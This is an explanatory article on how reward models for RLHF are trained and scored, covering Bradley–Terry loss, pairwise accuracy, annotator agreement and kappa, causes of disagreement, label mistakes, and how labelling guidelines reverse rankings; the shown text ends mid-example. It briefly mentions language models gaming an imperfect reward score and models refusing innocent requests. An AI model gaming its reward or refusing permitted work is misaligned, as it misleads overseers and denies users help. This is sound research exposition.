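# Annotator Guidelines, Annotator Disagreement and the Accuracy of Reward Models Across Preference Datasets

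## What does a reward model's accuracy measure?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of methods for turning raw language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one of the core intuitions for why these methods work is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

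The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the choices of annotators, who had instructions about what to look for.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers typically start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. They have this model, or several different models, write two or more responses to each of a set of prompts, then show the responses to annotators. An annotator is a person, or sometimes another language model, who labels which response is better. The prompts, responses and labels make up a preference dataset.

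The answer format varies between datasets. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no middle, so the annotator must favor one response. In the Anthropic case and others, the developers then discarded the strength of the preference and trained only on which response won. For some datasets, annotators instead rate each response separately, and the developers pair the top-rated response with a lower-rated one.

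Annotators also follow a labelling guideline that defines what counts as a better response. When a company buys labels from a data vendor, the two first agree on this guideline, which Lambert describes as an intricate document full of corner cases and priorities. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also points out that the "chosen" response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both can be wrong.

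To build the reward model, developers copy a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out the usual recipe for training it. The recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

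P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

For example, one response (A) to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" might give the times for soft and hard eggs in two sentences, while another (B) gives the same times and adds five paragraphs on altitude, egg size and peeling. If a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, it predicts that an annotator would pick A about 73% of the time, because exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. A single score has no meaning on its own because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

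Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score))

If the annotator picked A in the egg example, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up relative to A's. Suppose 100 annotators label this pair and 73 of them pick A. Those 73 labels push A's score up relative to B's, and the other 27 push it down. The pushes cancel when the gap is about 1.0, where the predicted share of annotators picking A matches the real share.

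Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved the general result that minimizing the loss brings the model's predicted probabilities as close as Bradley–Terry scores can get to the preference probabilities in the dataset. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weight each pair by how often the dataset compares it. The match can't always be exact. For example, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But training always targets the preferences in that particular dataset, under whatever guideline its annotators followed, and the loss includes no broader measure of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions,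 the rater's expertise and disagreement about values as other influences on real labels.

The language model writes responses to new prompts, the trained reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a language model trained for long enough against an imperfect score tends to produce bad responses that score well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mentions other uses for reward models, such as filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

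### Counting right answers

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Developers measure it on pairs the model did not see in training.

Evaluations differ in how they count tied scores. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives half a point when the two scores are equal, so a model that scores everything the same gets 50%. RewardBench, the benchmark introduced by Lambert and colleagues, counts a win only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. A model that gets 70 pairs out of 100 right, ties on 4 and gets 26 wrong has an accuracy of 72% under the first rule and 70% under the second. Exact ties are rare for a network that outputs long decimals but common for a language model that rates answers from 1 to 10, so the choice of rule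 can matter for the language model.

When annotators, rather than the reward model, rate two responses as equal, neither is preferred, so pairwise accuracy can't count the pair. Malik and colleagues built a separate test for such cases, with prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on it if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The rest of their benchmark shows one correct response with three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% on an ordinary pairwise test.

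Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that puts the preferred response ahead by 0.01 every time has the same accuracy as one that puts it ahead by 5. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained language models against a range of reward models. How much a reward model's scores varied across a language model's own responses correlated strongly with how fast reward rose in training, while accuracy on its own sometimes did not. Reward models with high accuracy on pairs from an existing dataset, but low accuracy on pairs from the language model being trained, worked poorly for training. Accuracy directly measures agreement with a particular set of labels. High accuracy is some evidence that a reward model will be useful, but fairly weak evidence if the test pairs look unlike what the model will have to score.

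### Three parts of a dataset

To see what can change between one set of labels and another, it helps to take a preference dataset apart. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of drawing any labelled pair as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and the responses)

The factors follow the order in which people build a dataset. Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models usually produce the responses, and an annotator labels them.

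A dataset can only record a preference about something that varies between the responses being compared. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction for starting conversations, which was to talk with the model about values. But PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. The two datasets therefore measure different preferences, regardless of which responses the annotators choose.

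*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) standardizes the names for changes in these factors, which earlier papers had used inconsistently. It defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. For preference data, the input is the prompt with its two responses, so covariate shift is a change in the first or second factor. Suppose one dataset is full of cooking questions and another is full of tax questions, and annotators for both follow the guideline "pick the more accurate answer". A reward model trained on the first dataset may still do badly on the second, because it has learned to recognize accurate answers about cooking but not about taxes.

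Concept shift is a change in the third factor, so that the same prompt and responses would get a different label. In the egg example, the two-sentence response A wins under the guideline "prefer the response that answers the question most directly", but B probably wins under "prefer the more thorough and informative response". With the same weights, the reward model that scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0 is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

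Labelling guidelines affect this third factor, while instructions on how to write prompts affect the first. A test set labelled under a different guideline from the training data therefore measures something different, even if both datasets have "helpfulness" in their names. A low score on it shows that the model's ranking differs from the one the test set's guideline produces, but the model may still have learned the guideline behind its training data.

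The inputs and the labelling rule usually both change from one preference dataset to another. Moreno-Torres and colleagues used the term concept shift only for cases in which the inputs stay fixed. They noted that both could in theory change together, but thought this rarer than the other kinds of shift and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of reward models trained on one dataset and evaluated on others in the same broad category, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. It lists prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies as things that may all differ between the two, so a drop in accuracy has no single obvious cause. The looser definition in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) fits these tests better because it counts any change in the relation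 between input and label as concept shift, whether or not the inputs also change.

Even the looser definition is hard to apply when two datasets have no inputs in common. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then ill-defined, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples. If no prompt and pair of responses appears in both datasets, researchers can't check whether the label changed without labeling the same pairs again under the other guideline.

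### When a score falls

Researchers call accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset in-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on pairs from another source out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and found that for many pairs of datasets the two accuracies rose together in a nearly straight line once the axes were rescaled. The trend did not hold for some datasets, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) later found that it can reverse when models fit very noisy training labels. In most of these image tests, though, a label such as "frog" meant the same thing in both datasets, while "better" may not mean the same thing in two preference datasets.

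Suppose a reward model scores 75% on held-out pairs from its own dataset and 62% on pairs from a second one. If annotators labeled both datasets equally carefully and by the same criteria, the drop may mean that the model is worse at predicting preferences on the new material.

The second dataset may instead have more label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the annotator would give on careful reflection under the same guideline. (Annotators also disagree for legitimate reasons, which also limits how high a score can go.) If mistakes reverse 26 of every 100 labels, regardless of whether the model had the pair right, the model loses 19.5 of the 75 pairs in 100 that it would have got right on clean labels and gains 6.5 of the 25 it would have got wrong, so its measured accuracy is 62%.

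In the third case, the annotators made no mistakes, but the second guideline favors thorough answers where the first favored direct ones, and this reverses the same 26 labels in 100. Accuracy is 62% in all three cases, but a developer would want to retrain the model in the first and clean up the labels in the second. In the third, there may be nothing wrong with either the model or the labels, and the developer has to decide which guideline describes the behavior they want.

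## How often do annotators agree, and why do they disagree?

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot responses under the same guideline, they typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes and some from people wanting different things from a chatbot, but researchers dispute how much comes from each. The split affects how to interpret a reward model's score, because developers can correct only the mistakes.

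### Percentages and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs that two annotators label the same way. It depends heavily on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, annotators picked the best of four text samples. According to the main text, they agreed with OpenAI's researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing among four options gives only 25% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 73% that OpenAI later reported for a choice between two summaries.

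Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept their overall habits, such as choosing A 40% of the time, but ignored the responses. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 pairs and can choose A, B or a tie:

| | Annotator 2: A | Annotator 2: tie | Annotator 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|
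| Annotator 1: A | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Annotator 1: tie | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Annotator 1: B | 6 | 6 | 28 |

The annotators agree on 28 + 8 + 28 = 64 of the 100 pairs. Each chose A 40 times, a tie 20 times and B 40 times, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. Kappa is (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.44.

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between A and a tie the same as one between A and B. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, here 1 for A against a tie and 4 for A against B. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. In the table, 24 disagreements have a weight of 1 and 12 have a weight of 4, for a weighted total of 72. Chance would produce 32 of each kind, for a weighted total of 160, so weighted kappa is 1 − 72/160 = 0.55. If all 36 disagreements were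 between A and B and the annotators' totals stayed the same, plain kappa would still be 0.44, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.10.

When annotators must choose between A and B, and each chooses A and B equally often overall, plain kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. Studies with more than two annotators per pair often report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

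### Who agreed with whom

OpenAI published several of the best-known agreement figures. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers and hired annotators picked the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, covered a much wider range of requests. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a separate group who had produced no training data served as a check.

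Anthropic collected only one label per pair for its helpful and harmless data, so nobody can calculate agreement between the original crowdworkers. The company did compare some of their choices with its researchers' choices. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three new people label each of 1,000 helpfulness pairs. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people label pairs from the same source in a psychology experiment.

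Two benchmarks from 2024 also report agreement figures. *RMB*, a test for reward models, used students as annotators. *HREF*, a test of how well language models follow instructions, had four people label each pair and compared each person's label with the other three.

Several newer datasets use graded preferences and report weighted kappa. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair, marking one response as slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later released the direct choices between responses that the annotators had made alongside those ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to code, science and 13 languages besides English. The kappas for MultiPref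 and the HelpSteer2 ratings come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used the individual labels behind both datasets.

| Data | Who was compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| OpenAI summaries | Annotators with researchers | 77% | same |
| OpenAI summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% | same |
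| InstructGPT | Training annotators with each other | 72.6% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| InstructGPT | Separate group with each other | 77.3% | same |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Anthropic, helpful | New annotators with original labels | 59% | same |
| Anthropic | New annotators with original labels | 56.1% | Wu |
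| RMB | Students with each other | 70% for helpfulness, 86% for harmlessness | *RMB* |
| HREF | Each annotator with the other three | 67.0% | *HREF* |
| MultiPref | Annotators with each other | weighted kappa 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, ratings | Annotators with each other | weighted kappa 0.389 | same |
| HelpSteer2, choices | Annotators with each other | weighted kappa 0.489 | Wang and colleagues |
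| HelpSteer3 | Annotators with each other, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.890 | Wang and colleagues |

More expertise doesn't reliably lead to more agreement. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other no more often than the hired annotators agreed with them, although the margins of error overlap. The InstructGPT annotators who passed a screening test agreed with each other less often than a separate group who took no test. The test favored people who were good at spotting harmful output and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Such people may notice more reasons to prefer one response over another.

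### Why the figures don't form one scale

A higher agreement rate doesn't show that a dataset's labels are better, because the treatment of ties alone can change the rate a lot. In the worked example above, leaving out each pair that either annotator called a tie would raise agreement from 64% to 82%, because 56 of the remaining 68 pairs match. OpenAI left out every summary comparison in which someone expressed indifference, MultiPref kept its ties, and NVIDIA's annotators had no tie option when they made direct choices.

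Agreement also depends on the answer format. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response and also chose between the two. Weighted kappa is 0.389 for the differences in ratings and 0.489 for the choices. Zhang and colleagues may not have used exactly the same pairs as NVIDIA, but the gap makes sense because ratings can hide a preference. When two responses had the same overall helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The InstructGPT rankings may raise agreement because ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, some of which compare the best response with the worst.

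Some comparisons are also much harder than others. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, but about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between datasets in the table.

The annotators also worked under very different conditions. OpenAI's summarization team trained its annotators, held office hours for them and dismissed the weakest performers. MultiPref recruited 189 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. For each prompt, RMB's students read a list of key features, partly written by a language model, before they chose. A shared list probably pushes people toward the same answer.

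Filtering has the largest effect on agreement. HelpSteer2's kappa for helpfulness ratings started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its data vendor clarified the guideline, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five. It reached 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped pairs on which those three ratings were more than two points apart. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. For the direct choices, similar filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 also comes from data filtered in this way.

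A filter like this would produce a high kappa even from meaningless labels. Suppose three annotators each roll a die to choose one of NVIDIA's six options, which run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and skip 0. If developers drop every pair whose three labels span more than two points, only about 28% of pairs remain, but weighted kappa on those pairs is about 0.83. The real labels were far better than dice rolls, since the rule removed only 10% of the pairs, but the filtered kappa alone can't show that.

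With five annotators, the rule removes no comparisons, because at least three must favor the same response. If they choose −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3, the developers keep 2, 2 and 3, and a 3–2 split enters the dataset as a unanimous preference. The kappas from before filtering are the right ones for judging how often people disagree, and they range from about 0.27 to 0.49.

### Ten reasons to disagree

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they restored the labels that NVIDIA had filtered out, and treated a rating gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. Disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

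They read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other opens a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
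| Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic problem | 4% | 4% |
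| Comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse in different ways | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Faulty answers to a question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The categories are therefore usable but imprecise, and the samples are small, so a gap of a few points between the columns means little. The datasets' different handling of unsafe content can explain the zeros for HelpSteer2. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's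 harmlessness data, while NVIDIA told HelpSteer2's annotators to flag unsafe content.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. This is good evidence that sensible people could prefer either response in most disputed pairs, but weaker evidence that the annotators had stable tastes and acted on them, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses. An annotator who firmly prefers short answers can leave the same label as one who chose at random.

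The frequencies come only from disputed pairs, so they also can't show how much a difference in length raises the chance of a dispute. Many of the pairs that annotators agreed on may have differed in length too. The errors category, which covers faults in the responses, also mixes label noise with real differences of opinion. An annotator who misses a fault adds noise, while one who notices it but considers it minor is expressing an opinion.

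### Mistakes

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for bad labels in Anthropic's data by checking each human label against eight reward models with high RewardBench scores. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%. A majority therefore disagreed with the label on just over a quarter of pairs overall, including 39% of the harmlessness pairs and 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

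The test is partly circular because a reward model scores well on RewardBench by agreeing with its labels. The committee's votes therefore show where Anthropic's annotators depart from that benchmark. Anthropic deliberately gave its annotators no strict definition of helpfulness or harmlessness, so their labels could differ from RewardBench's without either being wrong. The eight models' votes are also not independent if the models learned from the same data. Yeh and colleagues say that models of this kind typically train on datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

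To check the votes, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of support among the models. These annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The researchers then examined the pairs on which all eight models and the new human majority opposed the original label, and judged that label to be a clear mistake in 64% of them. In one such pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The original annotator chose a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

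By contrast, mislabelling explained only 2% of the pairs on which the three new annotators disagreed with each other. The main causes were different thresholds for how bad a flaw was (37%), different criteria (29%) and highly subjective questions (28%).

So the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which people disagree, whereas Yeh and colleagues found most of their clear mistakes in pairs where almost anyone but the original annotator would have chosen the other response. Such mistakes seem fairly rare. Even if 64% of the labels that all eight models rejected were mistakes, those mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The human sample was small, though, and there could be other mistakes among the pairs on which the models disagreed.

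De Langis and colleagues found little sign that carelessness explains disagreement between annotators. They blurred the text on the screen, and annotators had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. People often skipped the ends of responses, especially responses they went on to reject. But annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text (57% of the words) as those who agreed (58%). Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. Although the differences were small, this looks more like difficulty with a close call than carelessness.

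Discussion also seems to resolve many disputes. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summary comparisons they had discussed with each other. Most of their initial disagreements may have been oversights, but people also defer to confident colleagues, and *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) urges caution about the figure.

### Labels without a preference behind them

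Some annotators may have no preference to report, in which case their labels are neither mistakes nor expressions of taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply an idea from survey research to preference data. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and construct a different one the next time.

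PRISM users rated responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the dataset for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). The paper emphasizes that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own near-duplicates. The overall rate could be lower because a few people supplied a large share of the pairs and rated them consistently.

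In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures, such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

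The researchers picked these 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the percentages don't show that 57% of all preference labels are empty. They also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave people anything to have a view about, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent rating of a generic greeting was classed as a non-attitude. The data are also ratings rather than choices, and someone who gives a response 87 one day and 54 the next might prefer it to the same alternative both times.

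They also tested whether rewording a prompt changes its rating, using three pairs of prompts with the same meaning from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

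The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction instead of averaging out. But the gap may also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Wu's experiment tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and wrote reasons for some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page for writing reasons presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not object on 91% of these 200 trials. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", even though it said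 Lucifer was a planet. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and a well-known study of choices between photographs of faces found a similar rate.

The 91% may overstate how many people were fooled. Two language models judged whether each participant had noticed, and they counted only participants who explicitly said that this was not the response they had chosen. Criticizing the swapped response didn't count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, for instance in a questionnaire at the end, and some wrote reasons that fit their original choice better than the swapped response.

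The experiment also measured memory of a choice more directly than the quality of the choice. Participants saw only one response on the second page and had no reason to expect a swap. Someone might compare two responses carefully, prefer A for a good reason and still not remember its wording a moment later. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses, and the software has already recorded the label. The result gives good reason to distrust written justifications, and it suggests that many people hold these preferences weakly. But it can't show how often they would choose differently if they compared the same pair again.

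### What repeat labelling would show

The direct test is to give the same person the same pair under the same guideline a few weeks later, with the left and right positions shuffled. In a simple model, each person has an underlying preference on every pair and occasionally slips. Let R be how often a person repeats their own choice, A how often two people agree, and s the share of pairs on which their underlying preferences match. If people slip independently and equally often on every pair, then

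A = s × R + (1 − s) × (1 − R), so s = (A + R − 1) / (2R − 1)

An agreement rate (A) of 73%, a typical figure from OpenAI's work, can occur whether or not people's real preferences differ. If people repeat their own choice 90% of the time, s is about 79%, so two people's real preferences differ on about a fifth of pairs. If they repeat it only 73% of the time, s is 100%, and slips account for all the disagreement.

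In practice, people probably slip more often on close calls, so researchers would need to estimate R separately for easy and hard pairs. They would also need to wait long enough before repeating a question that annotators don't just remember their first answer. Consistent labels still might not follow the guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass a repeat test, and the remedy would be a clearer guideline.

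Their PRISM cases can't be used to estimate R, because they are ratings and the 44 identical cases were chosen for being inconsistent. Few other datasets can be used either, because developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice.

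## How do labelling instructions change which response counts as better?

Developers give annotators different criteria for comparing responses, and these differences can reverse which response wins even when no annotator makes a mistake. Anthropic asked some annotators which of two responses was more helpful and others which was more harmful. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. It is much less clear how often such differences reverse the winner, because most experiments on instructions have measured how much annotators agree rather than which response they pick.

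### What developers asked for

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its data and reproduces parts of the instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, includes a long excerpt from the guideline for its final evaluations. Meta's Community Alignment dataset comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well language models can write like a particular Reddit community. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) takes its labels from Reddit users' votes on comments rather than from hired annotators.

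| Data | What people did | Which response counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Chose between two replies in their own conversation | The more helpful and honest one |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | Tried to provoke bad behavior, then picked the more harmful reply | The one they did not pick |
| InstructGPT, training | Ranked four to nine responses | The more helpful one, even at some cost to truthfulness or harmlessness |
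| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Rated and compared responses | Usually the more truthful and harmless one |
| HelpSteer2 | Rated each response separately | The one with the higher rating |
| Community Alignment | Chose one of four responses | The one the annotator personally prefers, with no outside standard |
| CommunityBench | Chose between two responses | The one that better fits a written profile of the community |
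| SHP | Voted on comments, with no labelling instructions | The one with the higher score |

Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it gave those on the helpfulness task a page of advice they could open, which Bai and colleagues reproduce. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An assistant that answers $317 must have made the number up, and Anthropic told workers never to reward this. In the better response, the assistant admits that it can't look up fares and gives a rough estimate. Anthropic also wanted concise answers to practical questions, so the two-sentence response about boiling eggs would probably beat the one with five extra paragraphs. When a user asked for something highly inappropriate, Anthropic wanted a polite refusal, which puts a rule about harm into the helpfulness data.

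Workers did not always follow Anthropic's written guideline. Anthropic warned them that the assistant very often fabricated web addresses, yet they often preferred responses with links that did not work. The guideline therefore only roughly describes which responses they labelled as better.

The instructions also changed while people were labelling. Anthropic sent its regular workers a Slack message with ideas for more advanced conversations, such as asking the model for vital information and treating factual errors in the reply as harmful. A worker who followed this suggestion might pick a polite but wrong answer about drug doses as the more harmful reply, while one who never saw it might pick a rude but correct one. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project. A single dataset can therefore contain labels from several versions of a guideline, usually with no record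 of which version applied.

Anthropic instructed its red-teaming workers to pick the worse reply, which then became part of the prompt for the next turn. As a result, red-teaming conversations moved toward worse behavior as they went on, while helpfulness conversations, in which workers picked the better reply, moved toward better behavior. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that other developers have red-teaming workers pick the better reply.

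OpenAI trained its reward model on one set of priorities and judged the finished language models by another. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model when to refuse, but the right threshold depends on the application, and the model might have started refusing innocent requests. The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what they really cared about.

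OpenAI's guideline for the final evaluations is much more specific than Anthropic's. It defines helpful, truthful and harmless separately, with examples for each. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response corrects the premise, and a response that calls the matter unclear is misleading. Early in the project, OpenAI asked annotators to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this took too much speculation about how people would use the output. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

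SHP is at the other extreme, with no labelling instructions. It treats one comment as better than another if it was posted later but still scored higher, which stops early comments from winning just because more people saw them. Voters may have rewarded good advice, a joke or a kind tone, and they weren't asked for their reasons.

### Three answers to one request

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord put a new padlock on my storage unit. How do I get it open?" The full answer explains step by step how to pick or cut the lock. The partial answer says that a locksmith may be able to open it if the user can prove the unit is theirs, and suggests how to complain to the landlord, but it doesn't explain how to defeat the lock. The third response is a one-sentence polite refusal. Here is how annotators might rank them under four of the guidelines:

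| Guideline | Likely ranking, best first | Pairs reversed, compared with InstructGPT training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Full, partial, refusal | None |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Partial, refusal, full | Two of three |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | Refusal, partial, full | Three of three |
| Community Alignment | Depends on the annotator | None to three |

Under the InstructGPT training guideline, the full answer wins because it does the most to solve the user's problem. In the final evaluations, the more truthful and harmless response usually wins, with an exception for a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. The partial answer beats the refusal under this exception because it is far more useful and hardly riskier. The full answer loses to both because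 the landlord may have had a right to lock the unit, and the user could damage someone else's property.

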